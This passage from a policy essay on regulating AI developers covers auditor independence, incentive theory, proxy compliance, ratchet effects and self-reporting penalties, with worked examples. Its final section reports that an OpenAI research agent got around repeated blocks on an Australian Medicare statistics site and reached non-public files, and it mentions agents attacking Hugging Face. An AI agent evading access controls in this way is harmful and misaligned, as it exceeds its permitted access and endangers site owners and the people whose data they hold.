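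A compromise would be to keep embedded assessors in place for two or three years, pay them with money from outside the company and have a separate team re-check some of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period before people move between audit and industry jobs. An assessor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient even if the developer isn't paying for the audit.

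### Liability for a false pass

The proposals cover disciplining auditors in more detail than making them pay for harm. The June 2026 version of SB 813 listed reasons to suspend or remove an auditor, including serious misstatements in reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. The federal draft would let the federal centre suspend or revoke an auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with similar powers, modelled on the US body set up under a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of public companies.

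Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce want auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence, according to the Assembly committee. But unlimited liability would be hard to enforce because auditors, like developers, can't pay more than they own. It might also lead auditors to fail acceptable models to protect themselves, or to avoid auditing the most dangerous models.

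A moderate sanction that the regulator reliably imposes could work better. For example, an auditor could lose its fee for a careless false pass and its licence for a deliberate one. Honest mistakes need different treatment, because a competent auditor can miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors that follow established best practices, as long as this doesn't leave a gap in liability. Such a gap could arise if the law protected the auditor and also let the developer use the audit certificate as a defence in court, because victims might then be unable to sue either one successfully.

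### How many auditors are available

There appears to be no reliable count of organizations able to audit the most advanced AI developers. The business groups, in the letter quoted by the Assembly committee, described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and resources. They were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage.

The pro-verification article in Fortune says most of the expertise is still inside the developers, but argues that talent isn't what's missing and points to existing organizations such as METR, which tests AI models. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that many assessors are fairly small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

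The budgets involved are small compared with developers' revenues. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. It was aiming for $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $6.5 million a year, or 0.065% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of leading AI companies, but no executives.

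A shortage of auditors makes random assignment less effective. With only three qualified auditors, a developer has a one in three chance of getting the most lenient one, and each auditor will probably work for the same developers again. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in the US this hasn't been enough without oversight. A regulator could start with less frequent audits of the largest developers and use pooled funding to train more auditors, instead of requiring more audits than the available staff can do well.

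## Telling real safety work from work on the score

Even an honest, well-funded auditor can score only what it knows how to measure. When a developer's fees or penalties depend on that score, the developer has a reason to move staff and computing power from everything else to the measured work. It can do this without cheating, and its systems may become more dangerous even as its total safety effort rises.

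### When a reward covers only one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test leaves out.

An AI developer might face the same choice between tested work, such as fixing failures on a known set of test questions, and open-ended work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for. Suppose it chooses t₁ units of tested work and t₂ units of open-ended work to maximise

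3t₁ + 3t₂ + a·t₁ − (t₁² + t₂² + t₁·t₂)/2

where a is the reward for each unit of tested work. Each kind of work is worth 3 per unit to the developer anyway, for example because it avoids lawsuits. The t₁·t₂ term makes each kind of work more expensive when the developer does more of the other, because both need the same few experts. Suppose also that a unit of tested work prevents 1 unit of harm to the public, while a unit of open-ended work prevents 3.

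| Reward per unit of tested work | Tested work | Open-ended work | Total safety effort | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A reward of 3 triples the tested work and raises total safety effort by half, but the developer prevents a quarter less harm. In general, a small reward for tested work reduces harm only if

B₁ > B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

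where B₁ and B₂ are the harm that a unit of tested and open-ended work prevents. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of open-ended work that each extra unit of tested work displaces, which is 0.5 in the example. The reward backfires because 1 is less than 3 × 0.5. If open-ended work prevented only 1 unit of harm, the reward would help. It would also help if the two kinds of work supported each other, as when tools built for the tests make it cheaper to search for new dangers.

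The condition comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward. They also explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though a late finish is easy to measure. A bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy and careful work, which are hard to measure. If that careful work is essential, a fixed payment is best. This supports a flat fee over a score-based charge when the most important safety work has no score. But the argument assumes that the builder does some careful work without a bonus, so it doesn't apply to a developer that would do no open-ended work even under a flat fee.

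Another remedy is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could have one team work on the scored tests and another on open-ended safety work, but a regulator would find it hard to stop the company from moving money between the two teams' budgets.

There is experimental evidence that people make this trade-off. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that a bonus for quantity lowered the quality of their work.

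### A vendor that does only what customers can see

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models a similar problem between an AI vendor, its customer and a regulator that can impose a fine only when it has evidence. The game has three steps:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much mitigation (harm-reducing work) to do.
2. The customer sees both choices. It adopts the system if the system is auditable enough to meet a set minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it.
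3. If harm occurs and there is evidence, the regulator fines the vendor. Evidence is more likely when the system is easier to audit and the customer monitors it more closely.

The vendor never exceeds the minimum for auditability, because doing so would cost money and make a fine more likely. The customer monitors because evidence helps it recover part of its losses. If the customer can't easily switch to another vendor, its threat to leave is weak, so it recovers less and has less reason to monitor. Evidence then becomes rarer, and the vendor mitigates less.

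In the paper's numerical example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring without mitigation, and society would be best off if the vendor removed all of that risk. The fine equals the harm. The vendor's mitigation, up to a maximum of 0.6, is

1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

where 0.2 is the minimum auditability, m is the customer's monitoring and Δ (delta) is the strength of independent audits. When switching is hard, the customer can recover only a tenth of its loss if there is evidence. When switching is easier, it can recover half.

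| Situation | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The vendor is equally auditable in all three rows, so someone who checked only that requirement couldn't tell the rows apart. The first two rows show proxy compliance. In the last row, the customer stops monitoring because no risk remains.

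The audit accounts for all of the final improvement. In this example, an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to remove the risk, however hard it is to switch. A larger fine would also help. If the fine doubles while switching stays hard and there is no independent audit, the same equations give mitigation of about 0.41. Unlike in Tsebelis's inspection game, the regulator here doesn't inspect less when the fine rises.

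Incident reports can also increase mitigation by giving the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's auditability. They help only if incidents reach the regulator in a form it can use, so the state laws' narrow definitions of an incident would limit the reports' effect. In the model, liability for the harm itself would remove the need for this evidence, but real victims usually have to prove their case.

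These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the effect of any policy. The model includes only one vendor, leaves out the vendor's long-term reputation and assumes everybody knows how risky the system is. An audit that is only for show would add very little to Δ.

### Simulations of firms that learn to game rules

Computer simulations can include more firms than these models. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 periods, with 30 runs for each kind of rule. Firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule required to openly breaking it. They learned which strategies earned the most and copied profitable competitors.

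One version had a vague limit on risky conduct, and another had a precise limit that software could check. A third kept the precise limit but adjusted it over time, made audits less predictable, and added outcome checks that could trigger a review when there were signs of harm, even if a firm was within the limit. The expected number of audits for a given budget stayed the same.

| Result | Vague limit | Precise limit | Precise limit with outcome checks and less predictable audits |
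|---|---|---|---|
| Firms just inside the limit | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Firms over the limit | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Harm to consumers (index) | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.177 |

The precise limit made it easier for firms to find profitable ways to take risks. Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome checks. In a smaller set of runs, removing them raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element of the audits raised it only to 0.179. Even with both measures, harm was no lower than under the vague limit.

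The precise limit also made the regulator's measurements more accurate. The measured share of firms just inside the limit rose from 28% to 40%, while the true share rose only from 37% to 41%. A regulator that adopts a clearer rule could therefore mistake better measurement for a large change in behaviour.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing about a month. In the main runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. The simulation compared 13 public tests with hidden versions that gave somewhat different weights to abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. It also measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the customers who needed those abilities.

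Hiding the tests reduced this gap for 10 of the 13 but widened it for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but developers had become stronger at reasoning because the full set of tests rewarded it more. The hidden version gave reasoning more weight, so scores rose even though the models served these customers no better. When the hidden versions used the same weights as the public ones, no test's gap widened consistently.

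In separate runs where developers followed fixed rules, at least 93% of the change in the gap came from the new weights, rather than from developers changing what they worked on. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how hidden tests affect scores than about whether the tests increase safety effort.

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce gaming, and which of them matter most. In Xufeng He's model, for example, a clear rule improves the regulator's measurements and also makes firms adjust faster and copy one another more. When the rule only improved the measurements, the share of firms just inside the limit stayed close to its level under the vague rule. However many times it is run, a simulation can't show how common gaming is among real firms.

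### How hospitals responded to report cards

Hospitals provide real-world evidence. New York began publishing the death rates of each hospital's heart bypass patients in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know more about a patient than the adjustment captures, so they could improve their results by turning away patients who were riskier than the adjusted rates accounted for.

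*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. It compared the change in the two states with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. This method removes the effect of anything that changed nationwide, such as better drugs, but it assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

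The study looked at all heart attack patients as well as those who had surgery. This mattered because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted, as measured by their hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Bypass operations became more common, but only for healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also increased, but the evidence on deaths was mixed.

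Surgical patients' death rate fell by about one percentage point under the report cards, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to hospitals choosing healthier patients rather than to better care. A study of surgical patients alone would therefore have made the report cards seem to work.

The report cards had at least one good effect, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, and the overall effect could have been better over a longer period because weak surgeons might have stopped operating and others might have improved.

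AI developers could also be selective, by submitting only their safest model for a rating or by blocking difficult medical questions that people would then take to a less careful chatbot. Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards might work better if they covered everyone with an illness instead of only those who had an operation. An AI regulator could likewise score every model a developer has released, and check what happens to people whose questions the models refuse.

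Report cards can also shift attention between aspects of quality. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied US nursing homes after they had to publish some quality measures. The published measures improved and the unpublished ones got worse. The homes did not seem to cut the resources they put into quality, so they probably shifted them toward the published measures. Lu (2023) described "cherry picking" and "teaching to the test" as responses to report cards in testimony to the US Senate.

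### What AI companies have done and what their staff say

There is less evidence about AI companies. Several leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Wang and colleagues studied whether the companies kept them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* reports that the study found widespread partial compliance and companies that used marketing as a form of reporting. This fits the paper's theory but is weak evidence for it, since companies may also have done little because the commitments carried no penalties.

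McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK about how their companies assess AI systems. Interviewees said companies tend to do the bare minimum the law requires and often see fines as an acceptable risk. Several suggested banning a company from an activity would work better, because it would hurt profits more.

Company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified. Interviewees said this gave staff a reason to do as little as possible, or even lie, to get the certificate. Some auditors discussed their findings with the company before making them official. Auditors mostly checked whether documents existed and looked less at their quality.

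Tests for bias were usually informal and depended on someone taking a personal interest. One senior data analyst said executives chose between model versions mainly by profit, even when staff had pointed out a bias.

These accounts show how a company's incentives can reach individual employees, but they are opinions, not measurements of behaviour. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional networks. Most worked in IT security, data analysis or business roles at companies that use AI, and none was a machine learning engineer. Staff at a frontier developer might give quite different accounts.

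### Signs of real effort

A regulator can check several signs of real safety work, but a developer can improve most of them without making its systems safer.

| Sign | How it can mislead | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on hidden tests | The hidden questions may reward different abilities, or the model may recognise that it is in a test | Use the same mix of questions as in the public test, and compare the results with real use |
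| Reported incidents | Better monitoring finds more incidents, and a drop in use produces fewer | Divide by the amount of use, and have outsiders search a sample of records |
| Staff, time and computing for safety | The developer may relabel other work or add staff just before an audit | Inspect payroll and computing records from random dates |
| Faults fixed | The developer may count one fault several times or fix only the easy ones | Weight faults by severity, and repeat the tests that found them |

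Hidden tests are most useful alongside public ones. If a developer's model scores 92 on public questions and 74 on hidden questions of the same kind, the developer has probably trained it for the public ones. If both scores rise together, real improvement is more likely.

Reported incidents can rise even when a model becomes safer. Suppose a model causes 100 incidents a year and its developer notices and reports 20 of them. The developer then makes the model safer and improves its monitoring, so the model causes 60 incidents a year and the developer notices half. Reported incidents rise from 20 to 30. A clean record is also poor evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. A developer with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 60% chance of causing none in ten years.

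Spending on staff is easier to verify, but it may not last. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that US nursing homes responded to inspections by hiring more and better staff and by admitting fewer patients. A regulator that measured staffing only around inspections would overestimate normal staffing. Companies' self-reported figures are even less reliable. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing home ratings, presents false reporting as a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it.

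The number of faults a developer fixes means little unless the regulator knows how many remain. Two teams that search separately can provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%, so it probably found about 30% of all the faults. That suggests a total of about 100, of which the two teams together found 58. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the same easy faults.

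### Comparisons that could show whether a rule works

Even reliable measurements don't show whether a rule caused an improvement, because developers might have made the same changes without it. A simple comparison of safety before and after a law is weak evidence because models and training methods change quickly.

Comparing states, as the hospital study did, would also be hard. A hospital treats patients in one place, but an AI developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If Illinois's audits make a model safer, people in states without audits benefit too, so a comparison between states would show no effect.

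Researchers could instead compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, such as $500 million in annual revenue. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, but more of the law applies to it. A sudden difference in safety effort at the threshold could then be an effect of the law.

There are far too few frontier developers for this comparison to work well. Researchers would need roughly 60 companies on each side of the threshold to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly large effect (half a standard deviation). Some companies may also stay below the threshold on purpose, as French companies did with the 50-employee rule. That would show the law affects behaviour, but it would also make the two groups less comparable. Researchers could reduce this problem by grouping companies by the revenue they had before the legislature chose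 the threshold.

Comparing different kinds of safety work within each developer would provide more data. Suppose a regulator lists 20 hazards, such as help with cyberattacks or advice on self-harm. For each of six developers, it randomly chooses ten hazards that will affect the developer's fee. It then tests every developer on all 20 with the same hidden questions, which gives 120 results. Results from the same developer are related, so the 120 provide less information than independent results would.

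The regulator would also need scores from before the experiment. If scores rose by 6 points on the ten chosen hazards and fell by 3 on the other ten, the 9-point difference between the groups would greatly exaggerate the benefit, because the average improvement across all 20 would be only 1.5 points. The fall in the other ten scores would suggest that the developer had moved effort away from those hazards. The regulator could keep the same minimum standard for all 20 hazards and vary only the reward, to avoid encouraging developers to neglect a serious danger.

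*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* predicts that when regulators or independent researchers get more access, the gap between a vendor's reported results and independent results should shrink, and the vendor should do more mitigation. Researchers could test this by comparing the gap before and after access increases. They could also study sectors that adopt purchasing requirements at different times. But a sector might adopt stricter requirements because it has had more accidents, which would make the requirements look less effective than they are.

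These comparisons are easier with data from before a rule takes effect. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so the state or independent researchers can still record developers' hidden-test scores, safety staffing and incident rates during 2027.

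## Revising standards without punishing good results or candid reports

Once a regulator has a year or two of scores and incident reports, it will want to use them, for example by raising the pass mark when developers score better than expected or penalizing a developer that reports a dangerous fault. Developers can predict both reactions, so they may hold their scores down (the ratchet effect) or stop looking for faults.

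### Why a good score can be expensive

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) studies this problem in planned economies, where planners commonly used an enterprise's current output to set its next target. An enterprise had to weigh the higher earnings from doing well now against the more ambitious target it would face later.

Suppose that a regulator pays a developer 1 for each point by which its safety score exceeds a standard. The standard starts at zero, and a score of e costs the developer e²/2. In the second year, the standard rises by k for each point the developer scored in the first. The developer values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, so it maximises

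e₁ − e₁²/2 + 0.9·(e₂ − k·e₁ − e₂²/2)

where e₁ and e₂ are its efforts in the two years. One more point in the first year earns 1 immediately and loses 0.9k a year later. The developer therefore chooses

e₁ = 1 − 0.9k

If the standard doesn't depend on the score, first-year effort is 1. If the standard rises one for one with the score, effort falls to 0.1, and if it rises by half as much, effort is 0.55. Second-year effort is 1 in all three cases, because the example has no third year in which a good score could hurt.

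The loss is larger when the harder standard lasts longer. If the standard rises one for one and stays in place for two years, each extra point reduces the value of the developer's later rewards by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the developer makes no effort. The loss is smaller when the developer cares less about the future. A company racing to release its next model might value next year's reward at only 0.3 times this year's, and its first-year effort would then be 0.7 under a one-for-one rise lasting one year.

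### When the regulator can't keep its promise

The regulator could promise not to use good scores against developers, but it may be tempted to break the promise once it has seen the scores. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) studied a planner who cannot make a binding promise and who deals with a firm. Only the firm knows whether it is highly productive or less productive.

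Suppose a strong AI developer pays e²/4 for a score of e, a weak one pays e²/2, and each point earns the developer 1. The strong developer makes its highest profit, 1, with a score of 2, and the weak one makes its highest profit, 0.5, with a score of 1. In the second year, the regulator adds a fixed charge equal to the profit the regulator thinks the developer can make.

A strong developer that scores 2 in the first year earns 1 that year, but it reveals its strength and keeps no profit in the second. If it scores only 1, it earns 0.75 in the first year. The regulator then mistakes it for a weak developer and charges it 0.5, which leaves it with 0.5 in the second year, worth 0.45 today. The strong developer therefore chooses to score 1, because it gives up 0.25 in the first year to gain 0.45. The weak developer has no such incentive to lower its score, because the regulator leaves it with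 no profit in the second year anyway.

The regulator can make hiding more expensive by paying more per point in the first year. In this example, it would have to pay at least 1.34 per point instead of 1 to be sure that the strong developer shows what it can do. Freixas and colleagues prove that, under fairly normal cost conditions, the best first-year reward is at least as high as it would be in a scheme that ran only once. If the two kinds of developer are very similar, however, the strong one loses so little by pretending that it may not be worth paying it to stop. At intermediate rewards, the strong developer hides some of the time.

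A regulator that can commit to a procedure for revising its standards doesn't have to keep them fixed. Freixas and colleagues cite work by Holmstrom on a Soviet scheme in which a revision procedure generally did better than fixed targets if the planner committed to the procedure in advance.

### Evidence that people hold back

The best measurement comes from a tree-planting company that pays its workers for each tree. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment there in June 2010. The manager normally looks at the ground and then sets a rate for the whole job. For the experiment, he chose two pieces of land that matched land the workers had recently planted at a fixed 16 cents per tree. He told them they would start at 16 cents, and that he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted, if they planted fewer trees than on the earlier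 land. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

After adjusting for weather, workers planted 19% fewer trees than under the fixed rate. On the smaller piece of land, where they expected to work about five days, output fell by 265 trees a day, or 15%. On the larger one, where they expected to work ten days and so had more to gain from a higher rate, it fell by 571 trees a day. Bellemare and Shearer give the second drop as 39.6% in their results and 30% in their introduction. The 30% figure fits better with the 1,821 trees a day that workers planted under the fixed rate.

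The experiment involved small crews and compared the same kind of work in different weeks, so the weather may have affected the result. On the smaller plot, most of the drop came on the second day, which suggests the workers needed time to agree on a slower pace. That could matter for AI, where a regulator deals with only a few large developers.

Competition may reduce the ratchet effect. In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect that nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. This result is less reassuring for AI regulation, because a worker whose employer punishes good results can leave for another employer, but an AI developer can't change regulators without giving up a market.

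Evidence from company managers is harder to interpret. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used a formal model to show that the tests in earlier studies could indicate a ratchet effect where none existed. No study appears to have measured the effect directly among AI developers.

### Handicapping the leader

A regulator that rewards the developer with the best safety score, as in the auction scheme, might want to give weaker developers a better chance. Whether this raises total effort depends on how far ahead the leader is.

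Economists often study such contests as all-pay auctions, in which everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Suppose two developers know each other's position. The prize is worth 10 to the leader and 4 to its rival, and whichever spends more wins. The rival will never spend more than 4, so the leader never needs to either. In equilibrium, the rival spends nothing 60% of the time.

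The regulator can handicap the leader by counting only part of its spending. The table shows the two developers' combined average spending, first for this contest and then for one in which the prize is worth 10 to each.

| Share of the leader's spending that counts | Total effort, prize worth 10 and 4 | Total effort, prize worth 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 7 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 4 |
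| 20% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 |

When one developer is ahead, handicapping it raises effort until the contest is even, which happens here at a handicap of 40%. The leader has to work harder because the rival has a better chance of winning. A stronger handicap makes the leader less likely to win than the rival, and effort falls again. When the two developers start out equal, any handicap reduces effort.

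Excluding the leader completely can also raise effort. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* discusses a 1993 result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries about lobbyists competing for a political favour. If the prize is worth 20, 10 and 9 to three contestants, their formula gives total spending of 7.5. If the contestant who values it most is excluded, the other two are closely matched and spend a total of 8.55. But if the values are 20, 18 and 9, the same exclusion reduces total spending from 17.1 to 6.75. The formula assumes that each contestant knows how much the others value the prize, and *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* warns that the result depends critically on its assumptions.

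*Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) makes different assumptions and finds no benefit from limiting entry. When an organiser shortlists the ablest players before they compete, none of them works harder than they would have if everyone had been admitted, and some work less. A regulator interested in safety has a further reason to keep the leader in the contest, because the leader's models may have the most users.

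A head start gives the weaker contestant free points instead of discounting the leader's. According to *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025), head starts usually fail to maximise effort because they partly replace the recipient's own effort. The example with values of 10 and 4 is an exception. Giving the weaker contestant 3 free points raises total effort from 2.8 to 5.8, but all of the increase comes from the leader, which must make up the 3 points before it can win.

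A milder handicap is to let the weaker contestant win ties. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) modelled contests in which effort falls as the stronger player becomes more likely to win a tie. Data from actual contests also support some help for the weaker side. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that a head start for the weaker contestant improved that contestant's performance and made the stronger one about 7 percentage points less likely to win. The head start mattered more when the gap in ability was large.

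If a regulator based handicaps on last year's scores, it would bring back the ratchet effect, because a developer could do badly this year to get better treatment next year. Basing them on something developers don't want to reduce, such as their revenue, would avoid most of this problem.

### Four ways to raise a standard

The regulator can keep raising its standards in several ways without penalising a developer for doing well. The table extends the two-year example to many years and shows the developer's average effort per year.

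| How the regulator sets the standard | Average effort |
|---|---|
| Ignores scores | 1.00 |
| Resets it every year to the developer's last score | 0.10 |
| Resets it every three years to the developer's average score | 0.27 |
| Resets it every three years to the developer's latest score | 0.67 |
| Resets it every year to the average of five developers, including this one | 0.82 |
| Resets it every year to the average of this developer's four rivals | 1.00 |

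Fixing the standard for three years still leaves developers some reason to hold back on safety. If the regulator bases the next standard on the average of all three scores, a good result in any year makes the standard harder for the next three years. If it uses only the latest score, the developer has full incentives for the first two years but makes no effort in the third. Real developers would do some work even in that year, because safety benefits them in other ways.

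A long fixed period is also risky when capabilities change within months. Answering 1% of dangerous weapons questions may be tolerable while a model's answers are poor, but not once they could help somebody build a weapon. The regulator could promise that for three years it won't raise the pass mark because of good scores on existing tests, while keeping the right to add tests for new dangers at any time. But developers may not trust this promise if the regulator can tighten the rules by calling something a new danger.

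Basing the standard on rivals' results removes the link between a developer's own score and its next target. It also helps supervisors tell when a good result came from luck. IESE, a business school, points out that they need to know whether a good result is temporary or permanent. If every developer's score jumps in the same year, the test probably became easier. *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study of managers in which targets that gave more weight to well-matched peers reduced the incentive to slack off.

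Well-matched peers may be hard to find among AI developers. A company that sells coding agents faces different dangers from one that runs a chatbot for teenagers. The few large developers could hold back together, as the tree planters seem to have done. If all five in the example agreed to limit their scores, their standards would stay low and each would save most of the cost of the work. A developer with a useful safety method might also keep it secret, since sharing it would raise its rivals' scores and therefore its own standard.

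The regulator could instead raise the standard when independent research finds a new danger or a cheaper safeguard. The advantage is that the standard would depend on what is dangerous and what is possible. But research takes time, and a safeguard that worked on last year's models may not work on this year's. Developers also hold much of the relevant knowledge, and they have a reason to publish less of it if publishing a new method leads to a stricter rule. The regulator might therefore have to fund research elsewhere or pay developers for methods that others can use.

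Finally, the regulator can raise the standard and compensate the developer whose good score caused the rise. In the two-year example with a one-for-one rise, a credit of 0.9 for each first-year point brings effort back to 1 because it equals the reward the developer expects to lose later. The regulator keeps the higher standard and can also apply it to developers that did nothing to raise it. The credit should be a one-time cash payment. If it were permission to do less safety work later, a developer could earn it by improving a weak model and use it to neglect a much more capable one.

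### When careful testing costs more

Penalties for faults can create a similar problem. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models, each with ten serious faults. The regulator fines a developer $1 million for each fault it learns about, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding each one. A developer that does no testing of its own pays $2 million on average. A careful developer that finds and reports six of its faults pays $6 million for those and an average of $800,000 for the other four, so testing and reporting more than triple its expected fines.

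Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the fine for a reported breach can be. Let s be the fine if the regulator discovers the breach itself, p the probability that it does so, and r the fine for a company that comes forward. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if

r ≤ p·s

In the example, p·s is $200,000, so a fine above that amount makes silence cheaper. The discount for reporting is the difference between the two fines:

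s − p·s = s·(1 − p)

or $800,000. If the regulator sets the reporter's fine at $200,000, the careful developer pays $1.2 million for the six faults it reports and expects to pay $800,000 for the rest. That is $2 million in total, the same as the developer that did no testing.

A fine of exactly p·s for a reported breach doesn't make breaches more attractive, because a company that breaks the rule pays the same on average whether it reports or stays silent. The regulator also saves work. If 20 of 100 companies report a breach and the regulator examines 20% of the others, it carries out 16 examinations instead of 20. For very minor breaches, this saving may not outweigh the work of handling the reports.

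The reporter's fine has to be lower still when examiners miss breaches. If they miss half of the breaches in the companies they examine, the chance of discovery drops to 10% and the fine can be no more than $100,000. This seems likely to matter for AI, where nobody has a reliable way to find every dangerous behaviour.

Kaplow and Shavell's condition mainly concerns companies that already know about a breach. Persuading a company to look for one takes more. If testing costs t for each fault it finds, testing and reporting is worthwhile only if

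r ≤ p·s − t

If testing costs $100,000 per fault, the reporter's fine has to fall from $200,000 to $100,000. But the lower fine weakens deterrence, because a shortcut that saves $150,000 and creates a fault would then be profitable. The regulator could avoid this conflict by keeping the fine at $200,000 and paying for the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator penalises developers for faults they didn't know about. If the law punishes only faults that a developer knew about and hid, the developer pays no fine for faults it never finds, so even waiving the fine for reported faults gives it no reason to pay for tests. Such a law must also require developers to test.

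A developer could also admit to a minor fault to hide a major one. Suppose the fine is 6 for reporting a major fault, 1 for reporting a minor one and 20 for hiding a major one. Calling a major fault minor saves 5 but risks an extra 19. To deter hiding, the regulator must therefore check at least 26% of minor reports (5/19) and 30% of developers that report nothing (6/20). It doesn't need to check developers that report a major fault.

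### Disclosure programmes in other industries

Kaplow and Shavell observed in 1994 that penalty reductions for admitting a violation were often modest, even where punishment was far from certain. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since offered much larger reductions. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the entire portion of the penalty that is based on the violation's seriousness.

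*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities used this programme. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the regulator had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the formula, since recent enforcement probably raises a company's estimate of p and immunity lowers r.

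In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. The facilities chose to take part, so some might have improved without the programme, but the result is evidence against the idea that companies mainly use disclosure to cover up poor behaviour.

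In US aviation, pilots and other staff can send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Because the reports go to a separate body, staff can more easily trust that nobody will use them for punishment. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement for near misses, but with only a few large developers, removing a developer's name may not hide its identity.

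### The Medicare portal incident

A reporting rule for AI developers has to handle incidents like the one in Australia on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around repeated blocks on a website for Medicare statistics. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

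Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates in local time, drawing on documents the Australian government released in November. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs, which the company had begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

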